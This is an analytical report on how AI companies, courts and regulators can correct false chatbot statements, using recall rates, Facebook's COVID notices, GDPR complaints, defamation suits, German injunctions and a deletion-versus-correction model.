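| The user opens it | 40% | 27,360 |

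About 27% of the people who got the false answer read the correction. No stage before the last loses more than a fifth of the people, and the biggest loss is the 41,040 who receive the message but never open it. If a reminder by another route got half of them to read it, the share would rise to 48%. This method could never reach more than 68%, because the company has lost or missed the other conversations.

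The search would also match some conversations that never contained the advice. Suppose it covers 10 million such conversations and wrongly matches 0.1% of them. If each conversation belongs to a different person, 10,000 people would get a correction for something the chatbot never told them. The company would be sending 82,000 messages, 12% of them to the wrong people. With 100 million such conversations, it would send 100,000 messages to the wrong people and only 72,000 to the right ones.

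A second, more careful check of the matches would help a great deal. If it removed 95% of the false matches and 5% of the true ones, the number of wrong messages would fall from 10,000 to 500, while the reach would fall only from 27% to 26%.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the error. Sending the bromide message to the wrong person does little harm, because they weren't going to eat bromide anyway. But if the chatbot had falsely accused a named teacher of theft, each message sent to the wrong person would tell someone new about the accusation.

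### Facebook's messages about COVID-19

In April 2020 Facebook announced that it would contact people who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful falsehoods about COVID-19 that it had since removed. A message in their news feeds would direct them to a World Health Organization (WHO) page debunking common myths (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). Facebook had not typically told users when they had engaged with debunked content, except for Russian disinformation, according to Axios' *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation* (2020).

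That's Nonsense's *Facebook to let users know if they’ve engaged with fake COVID-19 posts* pointed out that the first version of Facebook's notice invited people to help friends and family avoid false information, without telling them that they had engaged with some themselves. Recipients didn't understand why they had got it. A Facebook product manager quoted by Android Community said there was no "clear link" between the message and the posts people had interacted with.

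In December 2020 Facebook replaced it with a personal notification. According to Business Standard, the notification began "We removed a post you liked" and said the post had contained false and potentially harmful information. People who clicked on the notification saw a small picture of the post, how they had interacted with it and why Facebook had removed it.

Engadget's *Facebook adds new notifications for COVID-19 misinformation* objected that the new version still didn't debunk anything. Rosen wrote that it told people why the post was false, but his example said only that the post "included the false claim that COVID-19 doesn't exist". That identified the false claim but gave no reason to reject it, and readers had to go to another page for the facts.

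Facebook doesn't seem to have published how many people received or opened these notifications, or whether they changed anyone's mind. The closest figure is for its general prompts to visit health authorities' pages. By April 2020, Facebook had shown these to more than 2 billion people, and over 350 million, or about one in six, had clicked through. People might be more likely to click on a notification about something they had liked.

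Facebook also left out people who read a false post without reacting to it, probably the majority of those who saw it. An AI company could include such readers because it logs who received each answer.

A company should keep a list of everyone it has corrected, because it may later need to revise the correction. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that called COVID-19 man-made. In May it stopped, citing continuing investigations into the origin of the virus. If Facebook had notified anyone about such a post in the meantime, it would have told them that an open question was settled, and it should have written to them again.

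### What recall notices achieve

US car makers must write to owners within 60 days of reporting a safety defect to the regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls by the major manufacturers from 2018 to 2022. About 15 months after a repair became available, owners had had 62.1% of the vehicles repaired.

This rate differs from the share of owners who read the letter. Some owners learned of the recall from a dealer while their car was in for a service, which helps to explain why the rate is much higher, around 87%, for cars up to three years old. Others read the letter and did nothing. In a 2018 survey, 40% gave inconvenience as the main reason for not getting a recall repair. Giving up sodium bromide is easier than doing without a car for a day, so a correction might persuade more of its readers to act than a recall letter does.

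Recalls of household products work much better when companies contact buyers directly. In CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), an official reports that consumers returned, replaced or repaired about 50% of products when the company could contact all or nearly all of the buyers directly, compared with 6% when it relied on a press release.

Direct contact probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Consumers respond more to recalls of expensive products, and companies may be more likely to have complete customer lists for these. Recalls of personal emergency transmitters, whose owners had an obvious reason to care whether the devices worked, were among the most successful.

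Other figures for products are mostly low, and they are hard to compare:

- In 32 recalls that CPSC studied, about 25% of the people thought to be using the product contacted the company.
- The safety group behind Kids In Danger's *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed in the Children's Product Recall* (2024) found that companies successfully recalled 22% of the affected children's products that consumers already had.
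- Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, gives an overall rate of 65%, but this includes products that manufacturers and shops had not yet sold.

Low correction rates may understate how well recalls work. If a parent hears about a dangerous toy and throws it away, the recall has worked, but GAO points out that the official rate counts the toy as uncorrected.

Notices about legal settlements do even worse, although they offer money. Carlton Fields' *Take Notice FTC Reports on Claims Rates and Settlement Notices* summarises a US government study of 149 consumer class actions, in which the median claims rate was 9%. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Studies Class Action Settlement Notices Have Room to Improve* (2019), fewer than half of consumers understood the settlement emails. So many of the 27% who open the message in the bromide example may not understand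 the correction.

Some of the problems with car recall notices would matter less for chatbot corrections. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not be receiving its notices, partly because cars change hands and owners move. A chatbot account usually stays with the person who opened it. Some car owners also mistook recall letters for scams or sales pitches. An email about a dangerous chatbot answer could arouse the same suspicion, but a message inside the app should be more believable.

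Car recalls suggest that people who got a false answer should be contacted more than once. NHTSA found that repeated contact by several methods was significantly more effective than a single letter.

### The closest cases from AI companies

When a support chatbot at Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, invented a policy against using the tool on several machines, the company corrected it in a post on Reddit. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* reports that the correction took three hours and that some customers had already cancelled. The correction was fast, but a customer who got the false answer by email and didn't read Reddit could easily have missed it.

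On another occasion, ChatGPT began giving people nonsense. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Started Speaking Gibberish* reports that OpenAI announced the fix on its public status page. Users could see that the answers were gibberish, so individual messages would have added little, whereas nothing in a plausible but false answer about salt would alert them to the error.

### Missing chats, privacy and too many alerts

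If a user has deleted a conversation, or used a temporary chat that the company doesn't keep, the company may have nothing to search. Section 21(2)(b) of Singapore's falsehoods law has a similar gap, since it covers only people a platform knows had seen the falsehood. The company could keep a brief record of the topics each person asked about, but this would defeat the purpose of deleting the chat. A public list of serious errors would be better, though few people would look at it. In 2019 only 18% of the people NHTSA surveyed had used its website to check for vehicle recalls. If an error poses a grave danger, the company could show a notice to every user.

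Even if the company still has the conversations, people may not want it to search them, because they tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Automated searches would reduce the intrusion, particularly if no employee read the results and the company searched only for serious hazards. A company that already scans chats for abuse would need no new access, but it would be using private conversations for a new purpose, so it should tell users beforehand and let them opt out. It should not keep chats longer just to make corrections possible.

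Many people use a chatbot through another business, such as a pharmacy or a bank. The company that made the model may not know who they are, and would have to ask the business to pass on the correction. The business might not do so, but a correction can also be more effective when it comes from a familiar sender. In trials during the Takata airbag recall, letters from state motor vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times as high as those from manufacturers' notices alone. One car maker got a completion rate 350% higher than usual by sending notices jointly with an insurer. These trials involved an unusually serious defect and willing partners. Many other insurers hesitated to help because they worried about legal risks and their brands, and a pharmacy might well have the same worries about sending corrections for its chatbot.

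People would learn to ignore corrections if they received too many. Someone who gets ten answers a day, 1% of them wrong, would receive about 36 corrections a year, or three a month. Most would concern trivial matters. In focus groups on the Takata recall, owners recommended weekly contact, but they were dealing with a single defect that could kill them. The company should save emails and alerts for dangerous errors, and leave small corrections in the conversation, where users will find them when they return.

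A correction message may also remind people of a falsehood they had forgotten. Experiments suggest that repeating a claim in order to correct it seldom strengthens belief in it, so the main drawback is that the message wastes the attention of people who forgot the answer and never acted on it. That waste is acceptable if the message might also reach someone who is still taking bromide because of the answer, but not if it corrects a minor error about spinach.

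Companies have a reason not to publicise their errors, though a private message is less embarrassing than a public announcement. At the CPSC workshop, the consultant Walt Sanders described persuading a manufacturer to recall an $8,000 bicycle with a defective frame. The company feared a press release would damage its brand. It agreed to contact all 425 buyers directly and repair the frames, and in return the agency agreed not to publicise the recall.

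This suited the manufacturer, and the buyers could get their frames fixed. The same arrangement would be worse for chatbot users, because the company can't find everyone who got the answer. If it corrected 27,000 people privately and said nothing in public, the other 73,000 would be less likely to hear about the error than if a newspaper had reported it.

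## What do courts, regulators and companies do about false AI statements?

A law could make an unwilling company send a correction, but so far courts and companies have mostly used other remedies. German courts have ordered companies to stop repeating false AI statements, Americans are suing for money, and companies have blocked names or withdrawn products. None of the rulings below requires a company to contact people who have already read the false statement.

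| Legal route | Correction | Blocking or deletion | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes, including a duty to tell recipients | Yes | Fines and compensation |
| US defamation law | Courts seldom order it, but a retraction can reduce damages | Rarely | Yes, the main remedy |
| German law on false statements | Possible, but not the usual request in AI cases | Yes, by injunction | Mostly legal costs so far |
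| New York's bill A222 (not in force) | Encouraged, because it can remove liability | No | Yes |
| Singapore's POFMA, if it covers chatbots | Yes | Yes, in reserve | Fines for disobeying an order |

### The right to correct personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Three of its articles set out what happens when the data are wrong:

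- Article 16 gives people a right to have a company rectify inaccurate data about them without undue delay. If the data are incomplete, they can have them completed, for example with a supplementary statement.
- Article 17 gives them a right to erasure in certain cases, such as when the company has processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.
- Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient of the data about the rectification or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

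Article 19 looks a lot like a duty to send follow-up messages. Suppose a chatbot tells 300 users that a named teacher is a convicted thief. If the teacher gets the claim rectified and the users count as recipients, the company would have to tell all 300 of them, or show why it couldn't. This is only an interpretation, and none of the cases below tests it. The company would also have to notify the users before erasing the conversations, because afterwards it would no longer know whom to tell.

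These rights belong to the person the data describe, not to the person who was misled. They would not have helped the man who took sodium bromide, because the answer he got wasn't about any person. They don't protect companies either, as a Munich court confirmed in a case against Google described below.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two GDPR complaints about ChatGPT. The first, in April 2024, was on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to rectify or erase the data because correcting it was not possible. OpenAI could, however, block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking every prompt with the man's name would have stopped ChatGPT from giving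 the wrong birthday, but also from giving any accurate information about him.

The second complaint, which is much more serious, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that the answer falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill a third. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stops producing such errors.

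By then ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story. An article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says noyb attributed this to ChatGPT now searching the web when someone asks about a person. The Decoder, a news site, couldn't reproduce the story in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. It added that without the full chat history, nobody can rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts influenced the answer.

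The model may never have stored the false information that Holmen and noyb worry is still inside it. If ChatGPT's training data contained almost nothing about Holmen and it made up a story to fill the gap, there is no stored record to erase, and giving it access to real information is a better fix than deletion. But Holmen's greatest fear, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, was that "someone could read this output and believe it is true". Neither deletion nor fine-tuning would correct the beliefs of a neighbour who had already read it.

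Both complaints have gone to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, OpenAI's lead privacy regulator in the EU. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* includes a case record showing that the birthday complaint was still pending 19 months after filing. The Holmen complaint, which concerns a murder accusation, was still pending after 20 months, in about November 2026, according to noyb.

Fines have not been more successful. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI for several GDPR violations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". A Canadian investigation had a more modest result that may be more useful. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI intends to explain more clearly, within six months, how users can contest the accuracy of ChatGPT's information.

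### Defamation in the United States

American defamation law protects companies as well as people, and the usual remedy is money. Courts seldom order anyone to publish a correction, but many states have laws that reduce the damages if a publisher retracts promptly. Legislators mostly wrote these laws with newspapers and broadcasters in mind, so it is unclear how many of them would help an AI company.

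Refusing to retract can also count against the company. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An AI company can plausibly say that it didn't know what its chatbot would tell a particular user, but this is harder to say after the victim has written to complain.

| Case | What the AI system falsely claimed | Latest known outcome |
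|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general had sued a solar company | Sent back to state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist faced accusations of sexual assault and had a criminal record | Google's motion to dismiss failed, July 2026 |
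| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative was serving a life sentence for murder | Partly allowed to proceed, September 2026 |

Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because the only person known to have received ChatGPT's false answer, the journalist Fred Riehl, had little reason to believe it. The Georgia court decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's circumstances would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the answer would probably be false. OpenAI's disclaimers to users evidently helped its defense too, although in experiments general warnings often do little to change what people believe.

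Wolf River Electric may have a stronger case because it isn't a public figure and can point to lost business. Google's AI Overview cited several sources for the supposed lawsuit, but according to Wolf River's complaint, none of them mentioned one. The complaint, quoted in Reason's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), also describes a customer who asked about the claims in March 2025. Wolf River's chief executive said they were false, but the customer still cancelled a $150,000 contract.

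This customer got a correction, but from the accused company, which had an obvious reason to deny the story. A notice from Google admitting its summary was wrong might have saved the contract. Wolf River says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 because of the false claims. If even a small part of that is right, writing to customers who had seen the summary would have cost far less, provided Google could identify them.

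Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is mainly about what happened after he complained. He asked for a retraction and correction in December 2023, when Google's chatbot was called Bard, and wrote to Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The suit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October. Google's spokesperson, quoted by PPC Land, replied that the claims mostly concerned errors in Bard that the company had addressed in 2023.

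In Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the judge refused to dismiss the case and noted that a refusal to retract can support an inference of actual malice. The ruling doesn't establish that Google did anything wrong, because the judge had to assume at this stage that Starbuck's allegations were true. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge accepted that this was possible, but it seems more likely that the AI made up the number, since chatbots don't normally have access to such records. If Google does have a list of those users, it could send them corrections.

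James Keene's case shows how little a private apology can achieve. Keene complained in May and June 2025, and says Google apologised to him and blamed an unknown error. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegations that in June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence, and that others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a former drug "kingpin" in September. If the allegations are true, Google acknowledged the error to Keene but not to its users, and then made new errors of the same kind.

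*Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, a late 2025 article on the Starbuck suits, reported that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. Meta's settlement included hiring Starbuck as an adviser on political bias in its AI. That might improve future answers, but it doesn't correct the old ones for people who read them.

### Corrections that users have to ask for

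A chatbot may withdraw a false accusation as soon as someone asks about it again. The law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT-4 for examples of American law professors with criminal convictions. It named a real professor and said there had been allegations of plagiarism but no conviction. When Volokh asked for more detail, it apologised and said there had been no such allegations.

Volokh thinks the second answer would probably prevent a defamation claim over what that user had read, because the correction came promptly. But he points out in Reason's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that many people would reasonably stop after the first answer. They would go away believing the accusation. If 1,000 people ask the first question and 50 ask for more detail, the correction reaches 5% of them.

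Volokh suggests that the system could automatically recheck its answer before showing it, at least when the answer seems to accuse someone of misconduct. This is a good idea for accusations, which are a small share of answers and can do a lot of damage, but it won't catch every error. In Tsui's tests, models detected few of their own real errors, even when those errors appeared to come from someone else. Checking an accusation against a source would be safer than asking the model to recheck its own answer.

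### German injunctions

German courts have moved faster, and they mostly order companies to stop making the false statements. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg barred xAI from spreading a false statement that its Grok account on X had made about Campact, a German campaign group. In May 2026 an appeal court in Hamm ordered a cosmetic clinic to stop its chatbot from describing two doctors as specialists, a title they didn't hold. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the court rejected the clinic's argument that the chatbot was a third party. The clinic can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

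In the most instructive case, from Munich, Google's AI Overviews had linked a publishing house to subscription scams, apparently by confusing it with other companies. The publisher sent a warning on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so the publisher used an online form instead. The overview was largely unchanged on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

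At some point, new overviews began telling users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which amounts to a correction notice. Google argued that this made an injunction unnecessary. But the Munich court granted one for most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026), because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and nobody could be sure that its algorithms wouldn't produce the old claims again.

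The court's concern about the risk was reasonable, because the next search may produce different text. But the injunction also gives Google a reason to show no overview for searches about the publisher, since that would be the safest way to avoid a fine. This would also remove the warning about the mix-up, so someone who had read the original accusation in January would be less likely to see the correction.

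Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overview was a complete statement that stood on its own and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. It also found that some claims in the overview appeared on none of the linked pages, so the publisher couldn't have had them removed by suing the owners of those pages. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor, a reporter for Deutsche Welle.

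Vetrugno, an auditor and teaching assistant in private law, argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts are converging on the view that companies must answer for what their AI systems generate. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's application over AI-generated content about imitation scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). That case involved trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings may be compatible, but the law isn't settled.

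German law allows people to demand that someone publicly withdraw a false statement. The Munich publisher instead asked for an injunction, which it could get within months and which stops future damage without anyone having to trace past readers.

### Thirty days to put things right

A New York bill, A222, would prevent a chatbot's owner from disclaiming liability for financial loss or other demonstrable harm caused when the chatbot acts in place of a human representative and gives a user materially wrong information. The owner would avoid liability if it had "corrected the information and substantially or completely cured the harm" to the user within 30 days of notice of that harm (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, amended text, 2025).

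Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that a ticket is refundable. She cancels and loses $300. If she complains on 1 June and the airline corrects the information and repays her by the end of the month, it owes her nothing more. If it only apologises and fixes the chatbot, it is still liable, because it hasn't cured the harm. This standard is stricter than any in the experiments, which measured only whether people changed their minds.

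The bill has some gaps. If 500 passengers got the same wrong answer and only one complained, the airline could satisfy her and say nothing to the other 499. They could make their own claims, but only if they learned that the answer was wrong. A better version might protect the company only if it also made a reasonable effort to find and tell the others.

The 30-day clause wouldn't apply to bodily harm, which a separate part of the bill covers. This makes sense, since a company can't undo a poisoning by sending a message. But the company gets no explicit credit for a prompt warning in the cases where it could do the most good, although a warning that prevents an injury would still spare the company a claim. The bill also leaves out developers who license their technology to others, so a pharmacy would be responsible for its chatbot's answers and the maker of the underlying model would not.

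*Assembly Bill A222A* (New York State Senate, 2025) lists the bill as still in an Assembly committee in January 2026. An earlier version from the 2023–24 session didn't become law. If this one doesn't pass by the end of 2026, its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

### Could Singapore order a chatbot company to publish a correction?

POFMA, Singapore's law on correction orders, took effect three years before ChatGPT appeared, and it isn't obvious how it applies to chatbots. It has separate orders for people who communicate a falsehood and for intermediaries that carry one. According to the Act's text on Singapore Statutes Online, an intermediary gives users access to "materials originating from third parties", as a social network or search engine does. A chatbot might qualify when it displays a newspaper article, but no third party wrote the false sentences it generates itself.

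The company could then count as the communicator, because the Act covers anyone who makes a statement available to "one or more end-users in Singapore" through the internet. A minister could therefore send the company a Correction Direction, in principle even over an answer that only one person saw. This is an interpretation of the wording, and no Singapore court or ministry appears to have confirmed it.

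Two Singapore lawyers, who don't discuss POFMA, take a similar view of other laws. In *Chatbot glitches* (The Business Times, 2025), they write that generative AI creates messages instead of just delivering them, so a business could be directly responsible as the publisher of what its chatbot tells people.

Even if the Act applies, the minister would have to find that a correction is in the public interest. That is plausible if a chatbot gives thousands of people the same false answer about a vaccine, but much less so for one odd reply. The Act's express power to make a platform notify past viewers is in the section on intermediaries, so if the company counts as a communicator instead, the minister would need to rely on the more general rules for Correction Directions.

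### Blocked names and withdrawn models

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped to expose a bribery scandal and whom ChatGPT had falsely described as going to prison over it. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. ChatGPT also stopped at the name "David Mayer", but OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake and then lifted the block.

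In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download, had invented a rape allegation against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try out its models, and said it had never meant consumers to use Gemma for factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and people who had downloaded it kept their copies. The removal probably stopped some casual users from getting more false answers, but it did not correct any false answers and took away a tool that people were using for other things.

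These responses are crude, but companies choose them because an engineer can add a name to an output filter's list in minutes, test the change, and remove the name later if it causes trouble.

A language model produces each word by calculating with billions of numbers, called weights, and the same weights help produce answers on many subjects. It contains no list of facts where an engineer could correct an entry for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Researchers have methods for changing a particular fact by adjusting some of the weights, but the change often doesn't carry over to related questions. An adjusted model might answer "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" correctly and still mention him when someone asks about notorious murders in Norway. Making many such changes can also damage the model's other abilities.

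It is also hard to check that the false claim has gone. Suppose that after retraining, a model still makes the claim in one answer out of 1,000. If engineers ask it 100 times, the chance that they see no error is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

They would probably conclude they had fixed it. If 10,000 people then asked the same question, about ten would get the false claim.

A filter is more predictable, but it blocks a lot that it shouldn't. A filter on "James Keene" would affect everyone else with that name. It would also hide true facts about Keene himself, including that the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. A lawyer might be unable to get a summary of a document that mentions him, and someone who didn't want chatbots to read a web page could put his name on it. But a user who asked about "the man *Black Bird* is based on" might still get the false claim if the answer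 didn't include his name.

A company can avoid both problems by leaving the weights alone and giving the model reliable information to read before it answers. Web search seems to have done roughly this for Holmen. For a known error, the company could keep a short verified note, such as "Holmen has no criminal convictions", and supply it whenever a question seems to be about him. Later users would get a true answer instead of an error message. The note would have to identify the right Holmen, and the model might occasionally ignore it, but writing one would take an engineer only slightly longer than writing a filter.

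## When is deletion or blocking the better remedy?

Deletion and blocking work better than correction when most of the audience hasn't seen the falsehood yet, or when the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing it. Otherwise, the choice depends mainly on how many people who saw the falsehood would also see a correction, and how many new people would still find a copy after deletion.

### A simple comparison

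Suppose a chatbot's false answer about a medicine ends up on a public page. *N* people see it before anyone acts, and *M* people would see it afterwards. Each person who sees it and gets no correction counts as one unit of harm. A correction reaches a share $c_1$ of the earlier viewers and $c_2$ of the later ones, and removes a share *e* of the change in belief among the people it reaches. If the host deletes the page instead, a share *l* of the later viewers still find a copy. The harm that remains is then

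$$\text{after deletion: } N + lM$$

$$\text{after correction: } N(1 - c_1 e) + M(1 - c_2 e)$$

The table uses the illustrative values N = 80,000, M = 20,000, e = 0.6, $c_1$ = 0.27, $c_2$ = 0.9 and l = 0.2. The value of $c_1$ is the reach of a single follow-up message in the invented bromide example, and the rest are guesses.

| Remedy | Harm left among earlier viewers | Harm left among later viewers | Total |
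|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 80,000 | 4,000 | 84,000 |
| Correction | 67,040 | 9,200 | 76,240 |
| Correction with no follow-up message | 80,000 | 9,200 | 89,200 |
| Deletion and correction | 67,040 | 4,000 | 71,040 |

(The last row assumes that surviving copies carry no notice, and that earlier viewers get their correction as a message, since a notice on the page would disappear with it.)

Deletion protects later viewers better, but correction wins overall because most of the audience has already seen the answer and the message helps some of them. Without the message, deletion wins. The two remedies break even when

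$$c_1 = \frac{M(1 - l - c_2 e)}{Ne} = \frac{5{,}200}{48{,}000} \approx 0.11$$

So the company would need to reach about one earlier viewer in nine.

Deletion becomes the better remedy when the falsehood is caught early. If 20,000 people have seen the answer and 80,000 more would see it later, deletion leaves 36,000 units of harm and correction leaves 53,560. With the other values unchanged, correction leaves less harm only once about 62% of the eventual audience has seen the falsehood.

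The advantage of correction also depends on how well it works. If *e* were 0.4, perhaps because people had forgotten part of the correction, the total would be 84,160, practically the same as for deletion. (False beliefs can fade too, which would leave less for either remedy to fix.)

The formula also assumes that a correction can still undo the harm, but it may come too late for someone who has already taken a dangerous dose of the medicine. In the example, correction is better than deletion only if at least 40% of the earlier viewers it would otherwise have helped can still act on it. The formula leaves out the benefit of keeping a public record of the error and the harm of deleting something that later turns out to be true, both of which favour correction.

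### What takedowns and bans achieve

Removal works best in the first minutes. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, modelled how false and misleading stories spread on Twitter during the 2020 US election, using 10.5 million posts. In their simulations, removing everything about a story within 30 minutes reduced total posts by 93.8%, compared with 55.6% when removal came after four hours.

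Those figures are close to upper limits, because they are based on the assumption that the platform finds every misleading story and every post about it. Leaving the posts up but making them 10% less viral after the same four hours, for example by no longer recommending them, reduced the total by 45.3%, nearly as much as removal did.

Banning an account also stops its future posts. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) studied 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing them with influencers whose bans came later. After 12 months, the bans had reduced Google searches for these people by 63% (95% confidence interval 46 to 75%) and views of their Wikipedia pages by 43% (24 to 57%). Temporary bans also reduced attention.

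Searches and page views are useful measures because they don't depend on which platform the influencer moves to. But they measure general curiosity better than loyalty, because a committed fan who follows a banned influencer to Telegram has no need to look him up on Wikipedia.

A ban can at first draw attention to the banned person, which is called the Streisand effect. *How can we combat online misinformation?*, a 2022 review of remedies, cites research that found mentions of the conspiracy theorist David Icke on Facebook rose by 84% in the seven days after the platform removed him in 2020. This is only one case, and mentions may still have fallen in the long term. The review also describes "minion accounts", which appear after a ban and continue to promote the banned person's message.

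The largest single test came in January 2021, when Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (*Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, 2024) studied a panel of more than 500,000 users and found that misinformation fell among the banned accounts and their followers. They couldn't say how much the ban reduced it, because the ban coincided with the attack and the reaction to it. Many other people who regularly shared misinformation also left Twitter voluntarily. Miller and Hendrix (*Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, 2024) quote Horta Ribeiro's caution that sharing may have risen on other platforms to compensate.

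Twitter's longer campaign against vaccine misinformation, which ran from December 2020 to November 2022, looks much less successful. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed vaccine posts from a collection of over 400 million tweets. The most prominent American sceptics, who were the most likely targets, produced a smaller share of the posts after the removals began, but other sceptical communities grew. Sceptics' combined share of vaccine posts rose from roughly 25% before the policy to about 60% by the end of 2022, and their retweets per follower rose about 2.5 times. They also posted more about politics and civil liberties, possibly in reaction to the removals.

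It's hard to know how much of this Twitter's policy caused. One side's share can rise because the other side loses interest, and people had plenty of other reasons to argue about vaccines in 2021 and 2022. Broniatowski and colleagues think such a coincidence is implausible, but they describe their results as associations. The safest reading is that removing the leading accounts didn't stop the wider conversation from getting worse.

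Resentment may also be temporary. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, followed Twitter users who had taken part in a 2020 survey. Immediately after the January 2021 bans, these users linked to more politically extreme news sites, but over the following year their links moved back towards the centre. Conservatives were less likely than others to remain active, so the shift back may have happened partly because some of the most aggrieved users left.

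These studies mostly concern people whose followers can come to their defence. Few users would take offence if a company deleted a chatbot's answer about table salt, but more might if it deleted an answer about an election.

### Blocked sites

Blocking can reduce a message's spread even when the block is incomplete. On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, compared Twitter users in EU countries with users elsewhere in Europe, using 677,780 tweets about the war. Pro-Russia output fell by 13.6% among EU users, and by 21.7% among those who had interacted with the outlets or with someone who had.

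Other Twitter accounts don't seem to have replaced the pro-Russia material lost to the ban on RT and Sputnik. Those that had often posted such material cut their own output by 14.5%, perhaps because they had relied on the two outlets for stories. But the study covers only two weeks after the ban and can't show whether people moved to other platforms.

Three years later, the ban was often not enforced. ISD's *Holding the line* (2025), an audit by a group that researches extremism and disinformation, tested 58 web addresses linked to banned Russian outlets through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries. The providers blocked access in only 247 of the 1,044 tests (24%). Slovak providers blocked nothing, partly because the country's legal power to do so had expired. In May 2025, about 49,100 posts on X linked to the banned sites, not counting reposts.

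This doesn't mean that *l* was 0.76, because most people who could open a banned site never try. German providers blocked more of the sites than providers in the other five countries did, yet the most visitors came from Germany. Visits depend on demand as well as access, and a ban can increase demand. ISD's *Banning RT and Sputnik across Europe* reports that conspiracy groups took the ban as a sign that elites were hiding the truth, and that far-right Telegram users shared instructions for getting round it.

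People also get around blocks on chatbots. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% for two days, with no detectable effect afterwards, probably because they found ways around the ban, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Google searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about 52 percentage points. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found a rise in searches, which returned to earlier levels when the ban ended. Increased VPN use may last longer elsewhere. After the Philippines reversed a ban on the chat service Discord, use of one VPN there stayed high, according to TechRadar's *Proton VPN usage in the Philippines remains high despite the Discord ban*.

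Programmers wanted ChatGPT for work, so they had a strong reason to try to get around the block. Someone who would have come across a false health answer by chance has no such reason, because they don't know the answer exists. Blocking should therefore be better at preventing accidental exposure than at stopping people who are looking for the blocked material.

### Harms that a correction can't repair

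When harm doesn't depend on belief, *e* is zero. In the worked example, correction would then leave all 100,000 units of harm, while deletion would leave 84,000. Even a late deletion spares most of the people who would otherwise be harmed afterward.

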